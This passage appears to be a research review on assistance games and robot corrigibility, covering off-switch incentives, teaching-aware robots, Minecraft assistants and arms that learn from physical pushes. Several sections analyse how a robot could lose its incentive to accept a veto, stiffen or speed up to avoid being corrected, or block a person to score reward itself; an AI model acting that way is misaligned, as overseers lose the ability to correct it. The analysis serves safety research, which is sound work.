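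Both papers measure whether the pair makes the right meal, and Malik and colleagues also measure computing time and participants' ratings. In the soup example, the person corrects the robot in the sense that their pause changes its mistaken belief. But the example includes no way for the person to stop the robot, or for the robot to prevent the correction.

The planning in these papers nevertheless accounts for how the robot's and the person's actions will change the robot's belief, a step missing from Javdani and colleagues' shared-control arm. That arm's planner counted no loss from unplugging the joystick. Fisac and colleagues' robot would count the loss and give up some reward to keep the joystick connected. An exact solution to an assistance game includes this incentive automatically, but in the kitchen tasks the robot never has occasion to act on it.

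### A robot that builds the wrong shape whatever the person does

Exact planning is still too slow for most robots to do while they work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which a shortcut gives the exact answer. The paper also shows how a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want.

In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have already stacked one block on another, and each has one block left. The person wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

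The person moves first. Someone working alone who wants the wide shape can only place a block at the side. Someone working alone who wants the tall shape could start with either position, so a literal robot expects them to choose the side half of the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is $b$, its belief after seeing a block placed at the side is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

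That is the highest the belief can go, and it assumes a perfectly rational person. If $b = 0.2$, the belief rises only to 0.33. The robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it places its block on top and completes that shape. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

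This happens whenever $b$ is below one third, since the updated belief is one half at $b = 1/3$. More generally, a ceiling appears whenever every good first move toward one goal is also a good first move toward another. If the two goals share all their good first moves, the robot learns nothing.

The example depends on the person having only two moves. Real builders can also knock a block off, hold up a hand or put their block at the far end of the table. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* excludes such moves because they are very unlikely under either goal, but notes that a robot seeing one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act, so a person could use one to stop it. The result therefore shows that ordinary task moves can fail to correct a literal robot. A stop gesture or button would be a simple remedy, but the fault is still serious because people who think they are collaborating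 will try to correct the robot through the task first.

### How expecting to be taught removes the ceiling

A teaching-aware robot first models a person acting alone, then the literal robot that learns from that person, and then a person who anticipates the literal robot's response. It uses this last model to interpret the real person's behavior.

The imagined literal robot sometimes slips. Let its own $K$ be 1, and let $b$ be 0.2 again. After a block at the side, it is leaning toward the tall shape, but only by two to one, and it places its own block at the side 34 percent of the time. After a block on top it is certain of the tall shape, and it makes the wrong move only 12 percent of the time. The person's two moves therefore have these values:

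| The person wants | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, so a block at the side can mean only the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the real robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 1 after one move. The robot then places its block at the side, and the person gets the right shape. This works for any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1. The code is fairly intuitive, since the person starts with whatever distinguishes their shape from the other.

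The guarantee applies to games the paper calls *action-separable*, which satisfy two conditions. First, each goal must have its own signalling moves, none of which is a best signal for any other goal. Second, signalling must not reduce the pair's reward below what they could achieve if the robot already knew the goal. The first condition means that a game can't have more goals than the person has distinguishable moves, so two moves can't separate a mug, a bottle and a spoon. The second excludes the paperclip example, where the person gave up some reward to teach. An algorithm in the paper checks both conditions about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal, but it can't check whether the person is in fact teaching.

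The person must also be very reliable. In the example above, the paper's formulas raise the robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to only 0.31 if the person's $K$ is 1, which is below the literal robot's ceiling. At $K = 3$ the belief reaches 0.53, just enough to change what the robot does, and at $K = 10$ it reaches 0.95. The person must be even more reliable if the imagined literal robot rarely slips. If that robot's $K$ is 5 instead of 1, the advantage of starting on top for someone who wants the tall shape falls from 0.44 to 0.07, so the person has to respond to a much smaller difference.

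The paper validates the method only on this two-shape example. The computed curves cover a range of starting beliefs and levels of rationality, and the validation involved no people or physical robots.

### Steering the robot and switching it off

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls a robot corrigible if the person can convey any goal to it and achieve that goal, whatever the robot believed at first. In the off-switch literature, the word describes how the robot would respond to a person's ability to stop it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot's objective separate parts for deferring to the person, preserving their access to the switch, and earning reward for the task.

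In the block example, the two senses lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the person has placed a block at the side and can now also veto the robot's move. The literal robot assigns probability 1/3 to the wide shape, so it would choose to place its block on top. That move is worth +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, so in the notation used earlier $G = 2/3$, $L = 1/3$ and the incentive to wait for a rational person's answer is $\Delta = 1/3$. The robot would still wait if the person answered wrongly up to a third of the time. The teaching-aware robot is certain that its move is right, so $L = 0$ and $\Delta = 0$, and it has no reason to wait.

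The robot that the person can't steer through the task therefore has an incentive to accept a veto. The steerable robot loses that incentive because it learns what the person wants so quickly. The person is no worse off for this if the robot has learned correctly.

Its planning shortcut has the same effect because, like Javdani and colleagues' arm, the robot plans as if all uncertainty will be gone after the current step. This assumption is true in an action-separable game with a rational teacher, but it still leaves the robot no reason to value anything the person might do afterwards, such as pointing out that their first block was a mistake.

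### People who do not teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is.

The proof consists of two comparisons. A person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as a person who acts alone, because teaching is by definition an improvement on acting alone with that robot. The literal robot is also by definition the best partner for a person who acts alone, so replacing it with a teaching-aware robot can't improve that pair's performance.

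The block game shows the size of the effect. With $b = 0.2$, people who make no mistakes, and a maximum score of 2, the average scores are:

| | Teaching-aware robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Person acts as if alone | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time. The teaching-aware robot treats a start at the side as proof that they want the wide shape. At this prior, it does better on average than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach.

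Milli and Dragan then tested the two interpretations on data that other researchers had collected from 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid toward a goal, across tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants were simply asked to earn points. In the other, they also earned whatever points a second person scored after watching their route. Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot picked the true reward function.

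As the theorem predicts, wrongly assuming that a person is teaching was a worse error than wrongly assuming that they aren't. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal one for only 70 percent of those people. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop wasn't enough to explain the result with real people, so they concluded that people depart from the teaching model in other ways too.

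A more accurate model of people did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. For example, three joystick users might want the mug and six the bottle. Two of the mug users push left and one pushes straight ahead. Two of the bottle users push straight ahead and four push right. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives both groups a one-in-three chance of pushing straight ahead, so a robot that considers the two goals equally likely learns nothing from that push. A model that wrongly gives bottle users a two-in-three chance of pushing straight ahead predicts their behaviour worse. But it makes the robot favour the bottle after such a push, and two of the three people who pushed straight ahead did want the bottle.

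*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that, however accurate the robot's model is, a teaching-aware robot responds more to what people do than a literal one does, which gives them more control over the outcome. The block game supports this. With the teaching-aware robot, placing a block at the side always leads to the wide shape, and placing one on top always leads to the tall shape. With the literal robot, neither move affects the result.

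The averages in the table also don't show who gets the wrong shape. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, to which it had assigned a low probability. The teaching-aware robot gives all of those people the right shape even if they aren't teaching, because starting at the side is their only good move. It fails people who want the tall shape and start at the side, but they can avoid this next time by starting on top. That seems the better kind of failure for a robot that people use repeatedly. Jonnavittula and Losey's shared-control study, in which most people quickly picked up a robot's convention, gives some support to the idea that people would learn to do this.

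But the reply is about control and doesn't change Milli and Dragan's finding about accuracy. If the person isn't teaching, the robot may be certain but mistaken on the first attempt and, by the calculation above, have no incentive to wait for a veto.

### From four recipes to whole houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with at most six in the kitchens and the block game. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks.

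A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates the probability that each type of block belongs at each location and predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158.

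Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated this one 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that their assistant learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. Participants were impressed, but the researchers did not measure how often the assistant responded this way or how often it ignored a correction. The evidence is enough to say that the assistant can treat a correction as information about the goal.

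A footnote bears more directly on the rationale for deference. To help the standard algorithm, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place those blocks itself. Under the shared reward, the person's correct blocks count too, so the assistant would lose points by stopping the person from placing them. The assistant therefore has reason to leave the person free to work, both because their work is valuable and because it can learn from them. The value of that work would shrink as the assistant became able to build the whole house unaided.

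### Robots trained only on demonstrations

Some recent collaborative robots have no list of goals and no explicit belief about them. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on recordings of people assembling objects with a robot that another person controlled. These models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The robot hands over tools and parts when the person seems ready for them. Xu and colleagues describe the person's intent as a hidden variable, but the models never estimate it separately. They assume the current camera view is enough to show what the person needs.

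These robots tended to help too soon. The model outputs movements in chunks of 16 steps. In a recording made just before a handover, the image shows a person still at work, but the matching chunk already includes the robot reaching toward them. The model therefore learns to sometimes reach when the image shows that it should wait. In a small comparison with a collaborator who sat still for five minutes, a robot that carried out 12 steps before looking again started an average of seven unwanted handovers.

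Xu and colleagues fixed this by steering the robot toward waiting. The robot generates 16 candidate chunks, favours those that end near places where it had waited in the recordings, and pulls the chosen movement toward the nearest such place. Unwanted handovers fell to zero. The robot then waits for the person's signal much as the off-switch robot does, but it waits because its designers preferred waiting, rather than because it calculates that the person knows something it needs to know.

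In a study with 16 people assembling a radio, Xu and colleagues compared this robot with one that carried out only four steps at a time and had no steering. The steered robot finished sooner and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. It also bumped into people's hands more often, an average of 0.5 times per person compared with 0.06. They attribute this to the longer stretches between looks. At the speed they used, 12 steps take about 0.8 seconds, and the robot can't respond during that time if a person pulls their hand away.

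The five questions from the off-switch theorem have these answers for the main collaborative systems:

| Robot | Plans with the whole belief? | Treats correction as evidence about the objective? | Could outweigh a correction? | Values keeping the person able to correct it? | Copes when its model is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues; Malik and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including a pause | Yes, the person can't block its moves | Yes in principle, but untested | Poorly if the person neither teaches nor acts reliably; unlisted goals untested |
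| *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* | Yes, but one move can settle it | Yes, among listed goals | Yes, it makes the last move | No, it assumes the goal will be known | Stays steerable, but can be certain and wrong |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes, as learned probabilities | Yes, though they did not measure it | Yes, it can place and break blocks | Possibly, since its search looks ahead to the person's moves | Handles new houses; works with several models of people |
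| Xu and colleagues | No explicit belief | Only as a change in what the camera sees | Yes, for up to 12 steps | No, its designers built in waiting | Fewer false starts, but some collisions |

Researchers could use the kitchen game for the missing test of the fourth question. They could add a robot move that saves a turn but takes the only knife, which would keep the person from doing anything informative on the next turn. Malik and colleagues' method solves small versions of the game exactly in under a second, and the solution would show how unsure the robot has to be before it leaves the knife on the table.

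## Experiments in which people push a robot to correct it

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying their coffee mug so high that it would break if it slipped may push the arm down. Most arms built to work near people yield to the push, then return to their old path once the person lets go. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains that such a robot goes back because it "stubbornly believes it is correct". *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat the push as evidence about the objective and change the rest of its plan. As the off-switch argument requires, the robot doesn't know the objective, the person does, and the push physically overrides the robot.

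### From a push to a new objective

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, combined that paper with a 2018 sequel and gave the fullest version of the mathematics. They describe the problem as a POMDP whose hidden part is θ, a list of weights on features such as the mug's height and tilt. The arm moves according to the sum of two torques, $u_r$ from its motors and $u_h$ from the person's push. The reward at each moment is

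$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_r, u_h) - \lambda \|u_h\|^2$$

where $x$ is the position and velocity of the joints, φ lists the features and λ is a positive constant. The first term measures how well the task is going by the person's standards. The second subtracts something for the effort of pushing.

To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of why people push. Losey and colleagues use the noisily rational person:

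$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) \propto \exp\big(Q(x, u_r + u_h; \theta)\big)$$

$Q$ is the reward that the combined motion leads to if the robot behaves perfectly from then on. Treating pushes as random disturbances means assuming that the probability of each push does not depend on θ, so no push could change the robot's belief about θ.

An arm with seven joints has to respond within about a second, which rules out an exact solution. The researchers simplify the problem in four steps:

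1. The robot plans as if it will know θ at the next moment. Javdani and colleagues took the same shortcut with their joystick arm.
2. It replaces its belief with the single most probable θ, written $\hat\theta$.
3. It plans one complete path $\xi_r$, the path with the highest $\hat\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where Φ adds up the features along the way.
4. It converts the push into a path $\xi_h$ that the person seems to want, by bending its own path smoothly in the direction of the push and leaving both ends fixed.

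The likelihood of $\xi_h$ is then roughly the exponential of $\theta \cdot [\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)]$ minus a penalty for the size of the change. The robot's prior is a bell curve with variance α around its initial estimate. Maximizing the product of the two gives a very simple rule:

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big]$$

Suppose closeness to the table is a feature scored from 0 to 1, and pushing the arm down raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 along the path. With α = 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot replans with the new weight, so it stays low after the person lets go and would also carry the mug low over a second table later on.

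People rarely change only what they mean to change. The same downward push might tip the mug and reduce its uprightness from 0.9 to 0.8. The rule would then lower the weight on uprightness by 0.1, and the robot would take less care to keep the mug level. The 2018 sequel dealt with this problem, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) publicized the work to readers interested in AI safety. The remedy is to assume that each push is meant to change one feature, and to update only the feature that changed most. The robot would then learn about height and ignore the tilt. But if the accidental tilt were larger than the intended change in height, the robot would learn only from the tilt.

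### Yielding and learning are separate mechanisms

An arm that accepts a push in this way does two different things. It moves when the person pushes it, and it changes its plan. The movement comes from *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring centred on its planned path:

$$u_r = B_r(\dot q_r - \dot q) + K_r(q_r - q)$$

Here $q$ is the arm's actual position, $q_r$ is the planned one, and the designer chooses the damping $B_r$ and the stiffness $K_r$. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path. The formula does not contain θ, so the arm yields by the same 10 centimetres whether the robot is 51 or 99 percent sure of the objective. It would yield just as far if the robot never learned anything, and the researchers built their comparison robot that way.

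The change of plan does depend on what the robot infers. In the full POMDP, the change would also be part of a choice made under uncertainty, because an exact solution would have the robot anticipate the person's future actions, as Losey and colleagues point out. The working robot instead applies the update after every push, without comparing the value of yielding with the value of carrying on, and plans as if $\hat\theta$ were certainly right. In the original paper, Bajcsy and colleagues wrote that the robot should consider a push "only for its information value", since it shouldn't count on a person to move it around. The shortcut in the first step goes further, because the robot uses information from pushes it has already received but gives no value in its planning to the information that future pushes might provide.

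The update rule's step size α is fixed, so the hundredth push changes the estimate as much as the first push of the same kind. The robot therefore never becomes harder to teach, even though it plans as if its estimate were certain. A careful Bayesian robot can become harder to teach as its confidence grows. For example, a shared-control arm that assigns 99 percent probability to the mug being the person's goal needs several contrary inputs before it favors another goal.

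Losey and colleagues also chose to leave some resistance in the arm, so that a person pushing it could feel whether the robot had learned the correction. They could have had the robot replan from wherever the person had moved it, but then it would never pull back, and the person couldn't feel where it planned to go or know whether to keep pushing.

Anca Dragan is an author of the CIRL paper, the off-switch paper and both papers on pushing, so the off-switch argument would have been easy to include. Neither paper on pushing cites the off-switch game, and the 2017 paper doesn't cite CIRL either. The longer paper mentions CIRL in one footnote, as the most general formulation of the problem, whose solution would give the best policy for the person as well as for the robot. Both papers study pushes because a robot that ignores them makes people repeat themselves.

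### What the penalty on effort rewards

Robohub describes the robot's aim as doing the task right with minimal human interaction. Most users would want that, but a robot can reduce how much people push it either by doing the task properly or by stiffening its joints, staying out of reach, or finishing before anyone reacts. The effort term in its objective rewards all four. Only the task term penalizes the last three, and only if the robot assigns some probability to being mistaken.

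Suppose the robot is carrying the mug high and the person wants it low with probability 0.3. An uncorrected mistake adds a loss of 3. A push fixes the mistake but adds a loss of 0.5 for the effort. The person also pushes needlessly one time in ten when the height is fine. If the arm is easy to push, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 0.19. If it is too stiff to push, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. A robot that plans with its whole belief about what the person wants therefore has a good reason to keep its arm easy to push.

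A robot that is certain the height is fine, however, expects to lose nothing by being stiff and 0.05 by being soft, because of the needless pushes. It would stiffen if it could, which matches what Benavoli and colleagues proved about off switches when answering lowers the payoff.

Losey and colleagues' robot uses a point estimate but has no tendency to stiffen, because the effort term affects nothing it computes. The robot chooses its path by the task features alone, and the effort term drops out of the learning rule because it doesn't depend on θ. The approximations removed both an uncertain robot's reason to stay easy to push and a confident robot's reason to avoid being pushed. Engineers who improved the planner by restoring the effort term, but kept the point estimate, would bring back only the reason to avoid being pushed.

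### Two studies on a seven-joint arm

The first study compared the learning robot with one that had the same soft controller but never updated its objective. The ten participants came from the Berkeley community, had technical backgrounds, and had never used the arm before. Each worked with both robots, in varying order. After a practice task, they corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. They attempted each task twice with each robot, and each movement took 15 seconds. The researchers chose the correct objective, showed participants the desired path, and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible.

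With the learning robot, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the one they were asked for. All three differences were highly significant. The survey used a seven-point scale, on which higher scores are better:

| | Yields only | Yields and learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
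| Collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm "would seem to fall into another mode". Predictability matters for correction because people who can't tell what a robot has learned will find it harder to judge whether it needs another push.

This is good evidence that people prefer a robot that learns from being pushed to one that merely yields. However, the robot was wrong at the start of every task and participants always knew the right answer, so they had a reason for every correction. The robot also had only one unknown weight, always the one that needed correcting, so it could not confuse one preference with another.

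The second study introduced that confusion. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught a robot arm that weighted path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the distance was wrong, and in the other both the distance and the angle were. Each person tried the original rule, which updates all the weights at once, and the rule that updates one at a time. The researchers told them which rule was in use but not how to teach the arm.

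When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule gave a final estimate closer to the true objective. When only the distance weight was wrong, the rule protected the cup-angle weight, which had been right from the start, but learned the distance weight less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo things the robot had learned by mistake. However, they didn't push significantly less or for significantly less time, and neither rule had a clear overall advantage in the path the arm followed.

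The benefit was clearer in a simulation of a person who tended to pull the arm toward themselves by accident. The simulated person had to intervene at 5.24 time steps on average with the original rule and at 3.56 with the new one. When the robot misreads fewer pushes, the person's corrections are a more accurate signal of what they want. That accuracy would give a robot more reason to stay correctable if it were weighing whether to do so. In these experiments, it saved the person work.

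### A version that keeps its uncertainty

Losey and colleagues tested how much performance a robot loses when it replaces its belief about the person's objective with a single estimate. They simulated a simple task with two possible objectives, where the robot initially gave the true one a probability of only 10 percent. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, the robot that kept its belief had a normalized regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the robot with a single estimate. The researchers considered this gap negligible beside the improvement over a robot that only yields. Judged by task performance, the single estimate was a reasonable simplification. But both simulated robots assumed they would know the objective at the next step, and the person could always reach them, so the comparison couldn't show any benefit from preserving the person's ability to reach the robot.

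*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) restores the robot's uncertainty about θ by replacing the fixed step size α with the gain of a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter keeps an average estimate of θ and a covariance matrix $P$, which records how unsure the robot is about each weight. The gain is larger when the robot is less sure.

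With one weight, a starting variance of 1 and measurement noise of 1, the first correction moves the estimate halfway toward the value it indicates, but the fifth moves it only a sixth of the way. A robot that tracks its uncertainty therefore becomes harder to teach as its uncertainty shrinks, unlike one that uses the fixed rule. Losey and O'Malley's model limits this effect by allowing preferences to drift between corrections. If the drift adds a variance of 0.1 each time, the fraction of the way each correction moves the estimate levels off at about 0.27.

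The robot uses its uncertainty about the person's preferences in two ways. During training, it chooses situations in which a correction would teach it most. If it already knows to avoid the laptop but is unsure about the table, it starts near the table. Once the person has stopped giving corrections, it plans cautiously. Suppose its estimated weight for crossing the table is +0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it planned using only that estimate, it would cross. Because it is cautious, it also considers weights one standard deviation above and below, finds that crossing could be worth −0.3, and goes around.

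Losey and O'Malley tested the learning part in simulation, without human participants, in 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the arm's starting position. The simulated person gave imperfect corrections, moving only the worst point on the robot's path. The robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than one using the standard rule, even though the researchers had matched the average step sizes. Choosing its own situations helped a robot most when it had already learned one preference well.

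This work comes closer than the rest to valuing correction, because the robot seeks corrections out. But the formula for choosing a situation minimizes the uncertainty that will remain *after* a correction and assumes the correction will come, so a starting position beyond the person's reach could score as well as one beside them. The robot begins planning cautiously only when nobody is there to intervene. The paper does not cover the off-switch case, in which an unsure robot does the real task while someone is there to stop it. It cites neither CIRL nor the off-switch game, and takes its cautious planning from *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and others that treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about the true one.

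Before a person gives a correction, the filter also calculates how much uncertainty the correction will remove. This helps with planning, but it means that a push that flatly contradicts the robot's estimate leaves the robot just as confident as a push that confirms it. A person might reasonably expect the contradiction to make the robot more hesitant.

### When people push and what they mean

A single push can mislead a robot even when the person is careful. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries toward a wet patch on a table. The person can hold only one arm at a time, and guiding it away from the wet patch pushes it toward the other arm and squeezes the bag. A robot that interprets each push separately concludes that the person wants the bag squeezed. In Li and colleagues'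 method, the robot scores the whole sequence of pushes under each possible objective and compares it with the best sequence that someone with that objective could have made. The score penalizes effort, so an objective that would have made the person's pushes pointless becomes less likely. In an online navigation task and an experiment with physical robots, this method worked better than interpreting pushes one by one or looking only at the final path.

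The largest body of data on when people push comes from a Yale study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It examined three assumptions behind earlier methods: that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the objective, that they can tell whether a correction is necessary, and that they trade precision against physical effort. People intervened earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and they sometimes intervened when it needed no help. In the off-switch calculation, needless interventions are mistakes that reduce the value of waiting for the person.

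In February 2026, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald reanalysed the data in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, covering 120 participants, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. Each participant supervised an arm for an hour while it put blocks into holes of matching colours. Sometimes it aimed slightly off target or for the wrong hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that a bonus depended on its success. In fact it followed preset routes, and everyone received the full bonus and an explanation afterwards. When pushed, the arm yielded and then headed for the nearest suitable hole. It did this without inferring anything about what the person wanted, so a change of course after a push is not by itself evidence of learning.

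Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict interventions from seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. It outperformed a model based only on the noisily rational account, in which people become more likely to intervene as the motion becomes less efficient. The arm's earlier movement mattered as well as its current position. Combining the moment of intervention with the position and direction of the first pull helped to identify the intended hole before the person had finished the correction. This combination added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very near the hole.

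Many people did not correct the robot until its movement was almost over. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) selected the corrections that came in the first 90 percent of the planned movement, which left only 876. Errors in this task may have been hard to see until the block was close to the board. Late corrections are still a problem for a robot that learns from being pushed, because someone watching an arm approves by doing nothing, whereas the person in the off-switch game gives an answer. If most objections arrive in the last tenth of the movement, a robot that interpreted the earlier silence as approval would often become more confident in a mistake. A robot that moved quickly through the final stretch could finish before anyone corrected it.

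Wang and Fitzgerald also try to predict when a person will correct the robot. They learn one measure of value by assuming that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they intervene, and another by assuming that the corrected path is better than the planned one at each of 30 matched points. Combining the two gave the most accurate estimates of the person's goal, and the estimates remained accurate for people whose corrections the model had not seen. The first measure alone best predicted the timing of corrections, with an average error of about a second. These predictions used the true goal and only movements that people corrected, so they don't cover whether someone will intervene at all.

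Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these values to control a robot, but they hope that doing so will reduce the need for later corrections. A robot with a second's warning of a correction could slow down and be easier to stop. It could also fix the problem before the person touched it, which would be better if it had understood the problem correctly. A planner with an effort penalty and a mistaken point estimate would instead have an incentive to use the warning to speed up.

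Some preferences are hard to express by moving the robot's arm. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object to avoid. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person correct the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves virtual objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since only the objects have changed, they must be the reason the motion is now acceptable. With a laptop and a cup side by side, none of the learning models could work out from movements of the arm that the laptop was the thing to avoid, but one could when the laptop was moved instead. The researchers made all the example corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study.

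In Ngui and colleagues' method, the robot learns from a correction without yielding to it, which is the reverse of impedance control. That is reasonable in a simulated lesson where the arm can't damage anything, but it would not help a person whose mug is about to hit the table. Ngui and colleagues present the method as a complement to pushing.

### The five questions for robots that learn from pushes

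Most of these robots plan with a single estimate of the person's objective. Li and colleagues' robot updates probabilities over a set of possible objectives, and Losey and O'Malley's tracks its uncertainty about each weight. Even in its cautious mode, Losey and O'Malley's robot plans for only one pessimistic set of weights when it uses the simplified form that makes this mode practical.

All of the learning methods treat a correction as evidence about the objective, which includes preferences about how to carry out a task as well as its destination. The joystick systems mostly infer only the destination. Whether a robot can resist a correction depends on its stiffness. In the user studies, the designers had chosen in advance to make the arms soft enough for people to move. A stiffer controller with the same learning rule would learn from a push while hardly moving.

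None of the robots gives any weight to keeping the person able to push it. A small change to the Berkeley experiments would test for this. The robot could choose between a slow path within the person's reach and a faster one outside it, and the researchers could see whether it chose the slow path more often when it was unsure of the objective. With the present planner it would not, because uncertainty does not affect which path it chooses.

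These methods cope with wrong weights, which they were designed to correct, and to some extent with clumsy pushes. A feature missing from the robot's model is a more serious problem. If someone pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the model includes only tables and cups, the basic rule changes the weights on tables and cups instead. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) set out to prevent this failure in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*.

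## Robots that yield when no known goal fits the person's behaviour

A robot that divides its belief between a mug and a bottle can represent uncertainty about which one the person wants, but not the possibility that the person wants neither, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Bobu and colleagues argued in 2018 that even robots that track their uncertainty fail for this reason. They proposed checking how well any known objective explains what the person is doing, a method later adapted for shared-control robots.

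### How a poor fit turns into confidence

Suppose a joystick can move left, ahead or right. The mug is on the left, slightly farther away than the bottle on the right. The robot expects someone who wants the mug to push left 90 percent of the time, ahead 8 percent and right 2 percent. For the bottle, it expects 94 percent right, 4 percent ahead and 2 percent left. The person wants a spoon, which isn't on the robot's list of possible goals. The spoon lies straight ahead, so they keep pushing ahead.

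Each of those pushes is twice as likely to come from someone who wants the mug as from someone who wants the bottle, so it doubles the odds on the mug. The robot's belief in the mug rises from 50 percent to 67, 80, 89, 94 and then 97 percent after five pushes. Yet someone who wanted the mug would push ahead five times in a row only about three times in a million, and someone who wanted the bottle about once in ten million. Bayes' rule divides by the total over the listed goals, so the robot's belief reflects only the ratio between them and not how badly both fit the pushes.

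The robot can recover this information if it also considers the possibility that the pushes are unrelated to either goal, which would make all three directions equally likely. Even if it initially gives this possibility a probability of only 1 percent, that probability rises to 57 percent after three pushes and 96 percent after five.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

Bobu and colleagues started from the robot arm that changes its objective when someone pushes it. Someone who pushes the arm away from their body may also lower it a little. If the arm's model includes distance from the table but not distance from the person, the arm wrongly learns to stay close to the table. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down.

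Their robot therefore compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat K = \frac{d}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of joints, and $\hat K$ is an estimate of the joystick model's rationality $K$, recalculated for each push. Suppose an arm has seven joints and the push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, $\hat K$ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, $\hat K$ is about 0.4, and most of the person's effort went into something the robot has no feature for.

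The robot converts $\hat K$ into a probability that the push was about a known feature and multiplies its usual learning step by that probability. If a push would normally raise the weight on closeness to the table by 0.3, a probability of 10 percent cuts the increase to 0.03.

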